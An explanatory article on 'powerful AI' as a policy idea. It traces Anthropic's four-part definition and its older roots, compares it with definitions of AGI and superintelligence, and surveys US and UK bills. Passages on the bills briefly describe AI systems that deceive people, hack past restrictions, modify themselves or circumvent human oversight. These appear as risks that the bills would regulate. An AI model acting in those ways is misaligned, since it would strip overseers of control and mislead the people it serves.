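# Powerful AI as a policy idea: what it means, what it is used to argue, and how far today's systems fit it

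## What powerful AI means and where the idea comes from

"Powerful AI" is a name for artificial intelligence that would equal or surpass the best human minds at most intellectual work, and that could act on its conclusions through computers and machines. Companies, legislators and campaigners argue about such systems under several names. This one comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In a letter of 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) answered a White House request for advice on a national AI plan, and before it recommended anything it defined the technology it had in mind. Powerful AI, on that definition, has four properties:

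1. Its intellect matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Anthropic lists biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Such a system could, for example, prove a theorem that had defeated mathematicians.
2. It can use every interface open to a person who works at a computer: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It could order chemicals from a supplier's website by clicking through the same pages as a purchasing clerk.
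3. It can work on a complicated task by itself for hours, days or even weeks, and ask for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would. Given a week to replace a firm's payroll program, it would write and test the code, and stop to ask how the firm treats unpaid leave.
4. It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. It needs no body of its own. It might run a night's experiments by sending instructions to a robot that moves liquids between test tubes.

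A system needs all four. A program that proved new theorems but could not work unsupervised for more than an hour would not qualify, nor would a tireless office assistant with ordinary judgement. The Nobel standard is vague because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, computer science or engineering. For most of Anthropic's examples, it can only mean something like "world-class". The definition covers only abilities, not the system's goals, whether anyone can control it, what it costs to run or how many people use it.

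Anthropic also described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" (a datacenter is a building full of networked computers) and wrote that it could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

### The basic terms

A *model* is the program that training produces. Developers run a very large amount of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and repeatedly change the numbers to improve the network's outputs. The final numbers are the model's *weights*. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Lawmakers like to use it as a measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do, and some laws apply only to models above a compute threshold.

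A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general models at a given time, so models lose the label as more capable ones appear. In March 2025, Anthropic gave its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example, but that model lost the label long ago. To support its claim that the model was the most capable AI system on the market, Anthropic cited *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems.

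Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights. Anybody can download, run and alter a model with *open weights*. The letter's example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its testers' questions about biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. The company did not think R1 itself had abilities that mattered directly to national security, but it worried about later models because a developer that has released weights cannot withdraw them.

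An *agent* is a model connected to tools that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using the result of each to choose the next. Where a chatbot might explain how to fix a software fault, an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Most of Anthropic's definition describes an agent, since only the Nobel standard concerns intellect alone and the rest is about acting. Anthropic's web summary of the letter cited Claude Code, the company's programming agent, as evidence that powerful AI would arrive soon.

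### From an essay to a White House letter

Both the definition and the phrase "country of geniuses" come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how good a world with advanced AI could be. The essay covers a period of five to ten years, and he needed a threshold to mark its start. He avoided the more common term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, because he found it imprecise and loaded with science fiction and hype. He used "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems across many domains, and left aside psychologists' dispute over whether that is one thing or several.

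His version is more demanding than the letter's. The system in the essay is "smarter than" a Nobel Prize winner, where Anthropic later wrote "matching or exceeding". It also does everything a remote worker can do, more skillfully than the most capable people in the world, whereas the letter requires only that it can navigate the interfaces. The essay includes two further properties, which together describe millions of copies that run much faster than human thought and can work together. Anthropic dropped these from the letter but kept the image of a country of geniuses that summed them up. The image fits the letter a little less well, because "country" referred to the many copies.

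Amodei suggested asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else holds the task back. He rejected both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. Some experiments take weeks, whoever designs them, because cells need time to grow. Particle physicists have too little data to choose between their many theories. Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits. A system could therefore fully meet the definition some years before its effects showed up in hospitals or economic statistics.

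The forecast became firmer between Amodei's essay and what Anthropic told Washington. In the essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, and that he would put the question aside. The letter's forecast keeps the "could", but its introduction states that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning by January 2029. In the web summary, Anthropic expects these systems in late 2026 or early 2027 and credits the forecast to Amodei's essay, which contains nothing so firm. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, gave *Politico* the same dates and the same four abilities in an interview that month. Willison passed on Clark's remarks in *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*, a post on his software blog, but wrote that he tends to ignore talk this full of hype about the future, especially from AI companies that are raising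 money and trying to influence policy. He was willing to listen to Clark because of Clark's long-running newsletter.

Amodei's later estimates are more tentative and slightly later. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* put powerful AI perhaps one to two years away, but possibly considerably further. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called it likely if AI's "scaling laws" held for another year or two. Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models get predictably better as developers add computing power. Counted from June, that points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

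### Older versions of the idea

The idea of a machine that outdoes the best human minds is about as old as the computer industry. Its classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make.

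Good added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which people who quote him often leave out. He also thought that human survival depended on building it early, a line that Gizmodo includes when it quotes the passage. His 1965 text therefore contains both today's case for speed and today's case for caution, a few sentences apart. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes this prediction in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay about superhuman machines.

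The term now in general use is "superintelligence", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish its meaning. Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. He left open what it would be made of and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because he did not consider them intellects; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. A country of geniuses might not have qualified under this definition, though Bostrom later accepted a collective kind of superintelligence.

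Bostrom expected superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century, based largely on a calculation of when computers would match the brain's processing power. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5,000 connections, which carry signals about 100 times a second at perhaps 5 bits a signal. Multiplying these gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec, scaling up from the retina's processing, had estimated only 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 reached 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, computers would pass Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom thought researchers could develop the software by imitating the brain.

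Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide public. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He no longer committed to a timeline, and said human-level machines might be years or centuries away. He worried that the step from those machines to superintelligence could be very quick, and that the result would be difficult to control. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he argued in the book that true AI might pose a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons.

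The 2024 version adds two things to these earlier ones. The first is that it includes action in the definition. Good and Bostrom defined their machines by intellect and treated what the machines might do as a consequence, while Amodei's definition includes using a mouse, working unsupervised for a week and controlling laboratory robots. The second is a near date from someone who was building the technology. Good and Bostrom had also offered dates, but as scholars forecasting what other people would do. Amodei's forecast also rests on growth in computing power, but he extrapolates from the measured improvement of models, some of them his own company's, rather than comparing machines with a brain. He has better information than an outside scholar, and also a commercial interest in the technology.

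### The "if" in the argument

In policy debates, the idea serves as a premise in arguments of the form "if such systems arrive soon, then governments should do X". Anthropic's letter follows this form by defining powerful AI, giving a date for its arrival, and then listing requests that range from more electricity for AI to tighter limits on chip exports.

The premise that powerful AI may arrive soon is used to argue for very different policies. Some people want to build faster, so that the United States gets there before China, while some legislators and campaigners want an outright ban. Intermediate proposals include compulsory testing, disclosure rules and a deliberate slowdown. Two people can agree on all four properties of powerful AI and on its arrival date and still want opposite laws, because each policy depends on further assumptions. Someone who argues that the United States should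 build more power stations because powerful AI may arrive in 2027 has to add, for instance, that a hostile state will otherwise build it first and that this would be worse. The case for a ban needs a different assumption, perhaps that nobody will be able to control the system, whoever builds it.

Amodei himself drew different conclusions from the same definition within two years. In a January 2026 essay, he repeated his 2024 definition and asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser on the day a country of 50 million people, all abler than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere in the world. The adviser would have to ask what the country wants, whether terrorists could hire its citizens or a dictator could use it to seize power, and whether it would put everyone else out of work or change the world too fast for anyone to cope. Amodei suggested that the adviser's report would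 probably describe the most serious national security threat in a century, and Fortune (2026) reported the essay as a call for policymakers to wake up. The argument relies heavily on the metaphor, because a country has aims, rivals and perhaps an army, and the definition mentions none of these. Even so, Amodei proposed only limited rules at that stage, while people found out whether the evidence supported stronger ones.

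By June he had gone much further, proposing that qualified outsiders test every model above a threshold of training compute and that the government be able to block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. His main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities, he wrote, had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (PBS News, 2026) quoted Amodei's reasoning that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles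 for legislation.

This is arguably consistent with what Amodei wrote in January, that much stronger measures might one day be right but would depend on stronger evidence of concrete danger. By his account, that evidence then came. His view of the risks changed, and so did the policy he argued for, though his definition of powerful AI stayed the same.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked for a slowdown. A slowdown that bound every company equally would tend to keep the leader in front, so the proposal could be read as self-interested. However, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who both run competing AI businesses, responded favourably, which counts against the view that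 it served Anthropic alone. Their approval doesn't answer Karpf's question of whether the AI industry should be setting its own pace at all.

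## How it differs from AGI and superintelligence

Most people who argue about such systems call them artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Roughly, AGI is AI about as capable as people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. Powerful AI falls between the two because it has to match the best specialists in most disciplines, which is more than most definitions of AGI require, but it does not have to beat them. However, definitions of AGI vary so much that a system can easily meet one and fail another.

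### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares machines with human workers. A machine has to act largely by itself and do better than people, not just as well. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. The question of physical work matters because many people earn their living by lifting, cooking, cleaning or driving.

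Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced a scale instead of a single threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system on its performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and its generality (how many tasks it does that well). There are five levels of performance above "no AI":

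1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
3. Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
4. Exceptional: at or above the 99th percentile. The original name was "Virtuoso".
5. Superhuman: better than every human being.

A system can reach any of these levels narrowly, on one task or a few, or generally, on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the skill in question, so an English essay is compared with the work of adults who are fluent in English. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. Those models wrote short essays at the Competent level but were worse at mathematics and at getting facts right.

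A Nobel Prize winner is well above the 99th percentile of scientists, so in the disciplines Anthropic lists, powerful AI would be at least Exceptional on this scale. Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's threshold for AGI at Exceptional too, but thought most other definitions were closer to Competent, two levels down.

The scale does not include a test, as Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks or set the share of them that a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high but below 100%, since no person is good at everything either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scale treats every system as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, notes that the choice of benchmarks and any later revision remain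 tied to the laboratory that wrote the scale.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and supplies tests for it. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. His co-authors include Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The paper adapts the broad groups into which psychologists who study intelligence tests have sorted human mental abilities. It uses ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

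The total hides a very uneven profile. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not retain what it learned from one session to the next. Adding up the domain scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores to greatly reduce this effect. In general knowledge, for example, GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts and zero in the fifth, culture. The ordinary average is 80. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, would strictly be zero because one score is zero. The published figure is 6.3, which is the result if the zero is replaced with about 0.0001. Anyone who thinks general intelligence means having no serious gaps will prefer the geometric mean, but it depends heavily on that replacement value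 and on how finely the tester divides up the abilities.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes the Google DeepMind co-founder's own scale. *Minimal AGI* can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. *Full AGI* covers the entire range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony, and superintelligence lies beyond that. Under Legg's test for minimal AGI, a system must first pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people then get full access to it and spend months looking for any such task that it fails, and the system qualifies if they find none.

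Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, sets a standard closer to full AGI. He means a system that has the full range of human cognitive capabilities and, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, shows them fairly consistently across settings. In September 2026, the DeepMind Institute, an essay forum that Legg and Hassabis direct with a Google colleague, adopted a similar definition of AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, lists the aspects of human cognition that such a system would have to match. Legg, who also co-wrote the 2023 scale, is therefore associated with several different thresholds.

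### Definitions of superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform anything that exists now across many very general domains. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way people are smarter than other animals.

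Amodei's 2024 essay described AI that had a little of each of Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. Anthropic's letter kept only the requirement for intellect and set a lower minimum for it, so powerful AI as the letter defines it need not be superintelligent in any of the three senses.

All these definitions compare machines with people. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to do without the comparison. They started from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned it into a formula:

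Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the whole history so far and picks the next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
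- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.
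- Σ (sigma) means "add these up", and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score. Its V is high for chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. Although this program does nothing well, it can learn a little in almost any environment.

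The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out a system's exact score, and a lawmaker could not use the formula as a threshold. The formula is useful here mainly because it shows that intelligence can be a continuous quantity with no natural dividing line at the human level.

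Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it in that way in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June on how AI might develop from human level to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Legg and Hutter are also among its authors. The report treats AGI and ASI as two regions on one continuum. AGI is at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, the same as Competent AGI on the 2023 scale. ASI outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks that interest people. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, working perhaps ten times faster. They chose 2010 because experts with unlimited technology could in principle build an ASI to solve the problem for them.

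The paper describes four routes from AGI to ASI, which could run in parallel: more computing power and data, a new kind of algorithm, large groups of AGIs working together, and AI that improves AI. It does not predict which will work or how fast. It also mentions a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks. By the paper's definitions, this system would fall between AGI and ASI, though it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. Powerful AI, at its minimum, is roughly this kind of system.

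### Four test cases

The first of four imaginary systems proves theorems that no mathematician has been able to prove, but it takes in problems as text, prints proofs and cannot operate a computer. The second consists of a million copies of a program with the intellectual ability of an average office clerk. The third is a single system that performs at the median human level in everything. The fourth is a chess program that no person can beat.

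| Definition | Theorem prover | Million clerks | Median in everything | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | No: one discipline, and it cannot act | No: ordinary intellect | No: ordinary intellect | No: one game |
| OpenAI's charter | No: proofs are a tiny part of paid work | No: clerical work is only part of the economy | No: it equals people but does not outperform them | No |
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman but narrow | Emerging or Competent AGI | Emerging or Competent AGI | Superhuman but narrow |
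| Hendrycks and colleagues | No: few marks outside mathematics and reasoning | Nearly: depends on the clerk's education | Nearly: the median adult is less than well educated | No: close to 0% |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No | Yes: one copy is enough | Yes | No |
| Hassabis's full range | No | No: nothing exceptional | No: nothing exceptional | No |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No: one field | Probably not: large organisations already exist | No | No |
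| ASI in Genewein and colleagues | No | No: clerks would not beat thousands of experts | No | No |
| Universal intelligence (no pass mark) | Low | A person's score or a little more | A person's score | Very low |

None of the four is powerful AI, because the definition requires both intellect and practical usefulness in one system. The theorem prover comes closest in intellect, and the clerks come closest in practical usefulness.

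The median system gets an uncertain rating on the 2023 scale because "median" is ambiguous. It could mean the median member of the whole population, who cannot speak Portuguese, read an X-ray or draft a will. A machine at that level would be unskilled at most skilled tasks, and so only Emerging. If "median" instead means the median of the people who have each skill, the machine would speak every language passably, read X-rays as well as an average radiologist and draft wills as well as an average solicitor. That would make it Competent AGI, with a range of skills no human has ever had. So two people who both define AGI as "human-level" may have very different machines in mind.

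Whether the median system counts as AGI also depends on the exact wording of Legg's standard. It qualifies if the standard is doing the tasks that most people can do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus quotes a post by Legg that sets a slightly higher standard, "better than typical human performance" on virtually all such tasks. A system exactly at the median would just miss that. Marcus, however, thought that Legg had made AGI easier to reach than the version the two of them had discussed in public a year before.

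The number of copies makes almost no difference to how the AI clerks are classified. One copy of an ordinary mind already counts as minimal AGI, and a million copies get the same rating on the 2023 scale. But the number would matter to an employment minister, because a million cheap clerks could transform an office economy even if none of them were clever.

### Why the definitions disagree

Part of the disagreement is about whether to compare the machine with a typical person or the best expert. A blog post called *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* argues for the typical person, on the grounds that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that nearly all of them fail must be flawed. This seems right about the word "general", but it is less helpful for policy, because the right comparison depends on the worry. Software as good as the median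 worker is enough to threaten jobs, whereas someone afraid of new weapons needs to know whether it matches the best scientists. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI and superintelligence, splits the term into three levels. "Weak" AGI performs at the average human level, "partial" AGI performs at expert level on most tasks with limited autonomy, and "full" AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks by itself at or above expert level. Powerful AI is closest to "full" AGI.

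The definitions also differ on whether a system must be able to act on its own. OpenAI includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, and Anthropic includes computer use, long independent work and the control of equipment in its description of powerful AI. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone, because the owner of a very capable model may still choose to use it only as a tool. This separation helps lawmakers, who can restrict how people use a model even when they can't limit its capabilities. But a definition based on capability alone leaves out much of what people fear about such systems, which is what they do unsupervised. In 2023 Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become practical at around the Exceptional level. Companies have since deployed agents without general agreement that their models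 had reached that level.

OpenAI's charter is also the only one of these definitions that measures performance at paid work. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition should depend on what a system can do, since law, ethics or public opinion might keep a capable system out of the workplace for years. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately leave out economic value. But test results can overstate how well a system performs in practice. Morris and colleagues give the example of the image generator DALL-E 2, which they rated Expert because it drew better than most people. They note that it might be only Competent in practice, because many users could not write the instructions that produced its best work. Anthropic's definition is also based on capability, so a system could count as powerful AI before anyone had put it to work.

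Whether to count one system or many matters mostly for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, and compare it with large groups of people. Hendrycks and colleagues test one model against one educated adult. Anthropic's letter defines a single system and then describes it as a country, so the definition could refer to one system or many.

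### Claims that AI has already crossed the line

The earliest of these claims dates from 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote that the chatbots of the day were already AGI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes Agüera y Arcas as still holding this view in September 2026. He treats generality and level of ability as separate. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general even though they were barely articulate. His claim therefore depends on defining AGI by breadth alone. Morris and colleagues' answer, from 2023, is that a model that can attempt any mathematics problem but often gets it wrong is not yet good enough at enough things. Their scale still classes such a model as AGI, but only as "Emerging AGI".

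In July 2026 Joshua Achiam, an AI researcher known for his work at OpenAI, stated that superhuman intelligence is here. If this means superhuman at some tasks, it has been true since Deep Blue at the latest. If it means superhuman at many important tasks, Genewein and colleagues agree that current models already outdo people in many respects, but they write that these models are not general enough to be AGI. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have to beat the best people in practically every field, including social skills, and ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it would have to beat whole organisations. Achiam's statement is reasonable if it means superhuman at many important tasks, but it does not show that AI meets either of these higher standards.

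Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the best-known claim on 3 September, at the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. Bauschard reports that he suggested people could reasonably think the AGI era had begun, and that he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that he said Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI. No test result could refute the claim about an era, which, as Bauschard points out, is a historical claim that people may be able to judge only in retrospect.

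To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, Astra would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Brockman stressed its skill at operating computers, which matters because a program that can run other software can do far more paid work than one that only gives advice. But Bauschard found no public evidence that it outperformed people at most such work, and settled on the term "proto-AGI". Brockman seems to have moved away from the charter's test. He acknowledged that a contractual clause that depended on AGI no longer exists, and described AGI as more of a mission or spiritual concept. OpenAI had already given AGI less prominence in a new statement of principles that April, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

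Other researchers were unconvinced. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. That objection matters only if intelligence is defined by efficient learning. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, found that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. If that speed extended to everything a person can do, it would be close to what Bostrom meant by speed superintelligence. The complaint about creativity is harder to sustain now that AI systems produce original mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list recent examples, including an AI system's proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, written in the proof-checking language Lean.

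According to Constantin, Legg told the *Financial Times* in September that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived. Legg works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, but his answer fits the DeepMind Institute's definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In its launch essay, the institute points out that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, and it expects those gaps to close soon. Under its definition, even a few such failures rule a system out, even if it has proved many theorems.

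## How bills and laws define superintelligence

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI has no legal consequences, but in a criminal law the choice between "match" and "exceed" could decide whether someone goes to prison. Legislators in Washington and campaigners in London have drafted three bills that define artificial superintelligence, each with a different threshold. None is law. Some politicians use the word far more loosely. In September 2026 President Trump said that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

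### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: three traits together

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, as S. 2938. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of these traits:

- It can make a device or software work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended settings and towards broad objectives.
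- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", including decision-making and learning.
- It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions by itself, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and that pose substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

Like the senators' bill, Anthropic's definition of powerful AI requires long independent work, but it requires Nobel-level rather than human-level intellectual ability and doesn't mention self-modification. A system that did prize-winning science but had no means of modifying itself could therefore be powerful AI without being superintelligence under the bill. In practice, the self-modification trait might be easy to establish, since the words "potentially" and "could plausibly" weaken the requirement. A model that writes good code for training other models arguably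 has the potential already.

The bill's duties apply to the developer of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its abilities. The developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that refused, or that deployed a system without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't ban superintelligence or require a system to pass the tests. The programme would give developers a report on the risks it found, but the bill wouldn't stop them from releasing a system even if those risks were serious.

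The bill treats superintelligence only as something to study. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, and would propose ways to prevent or manage it if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

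Hawley and Blumenthal's bill contains a lot of vague wording, but this does limited harm because the worst outcome of such a bill is a poorly aimed study. The programme would look for incidents such as a "loss-of-control scenario", which under the bill requires only that a system deviate from rules set by its designers or operators. That would include an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy, although most people would take the term to mean that nobody can stop the system.

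The Senate referred S. 2938 to its commerce committee on the day the bill was introduced, and Legisletter, a site that tracks legislation, lists no action since then. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The Sanders–Casar bill: either of two tests, or any one precursor

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), which would ban superintelligence permanently. Under the bill text, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Long autonomous work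 and self-modification are no longer separate requirements.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", along with any system that somebody could easily modify to that level. Reports of the introduced bill describe only systems that surpass people. Stan uses "beats", while Roll Call and the Associated Press story published by Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) use "exceeds". These are journalists' paraphrases, not the bill's text, but it would be odd for all three to drop "match" by accident. The early summary also counted "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity, although undermining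 one government is much easier. None of the three reports mentions this criterion.

The bill has a second ban with a much lower threshold. Del Schlangen went through the introduced text for the libertarian magazine Reason in November. The text restricts what it calls precursor characteristics, meaning abilities that might open the way to superintelligence, and it names six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and use inside the developer's own offices counts as deployment. The six include:

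- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it;
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving people;
- modifying its own functions.

This makes the definition of superintelligence almost redundant. It is hard to imagine a system that could disempower humanity but couldn't deceive anyone or break into a computer, so the precursor ban would have applied to it long before it became superintelligent.

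In addition to both bans, work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more would pause immediately until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

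Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. They compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Fortune says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it too will lapse in January.

### The British bill: what the system could do to the state

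ControlAI, a campaign group that wants superintelligence prohibited worldwide, drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It does not compare machines with the human mind.

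This definition depends on the state's defences as well as on the system. A fairly unintelligent system might meet it if the authorities were weak enough, and a system that met it could stop doing so if an army improved its computer security. A machine that could outthink every living scientist would not meet it if it had no way to get past the police.

Most of the bill is about precursors, which ministers would have to specify in regulations:

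- *Precursor resources* are measurable inputs, and the home secretary must list computing power as one. Designated suppliers would keep a register of who receives it, how much, and for what purpose so far as they know.
- *Precursor skills* are cyberattack, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", without meaningful human direction.
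- *Precursor accelerants* are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. Automated AI research must be on the list.

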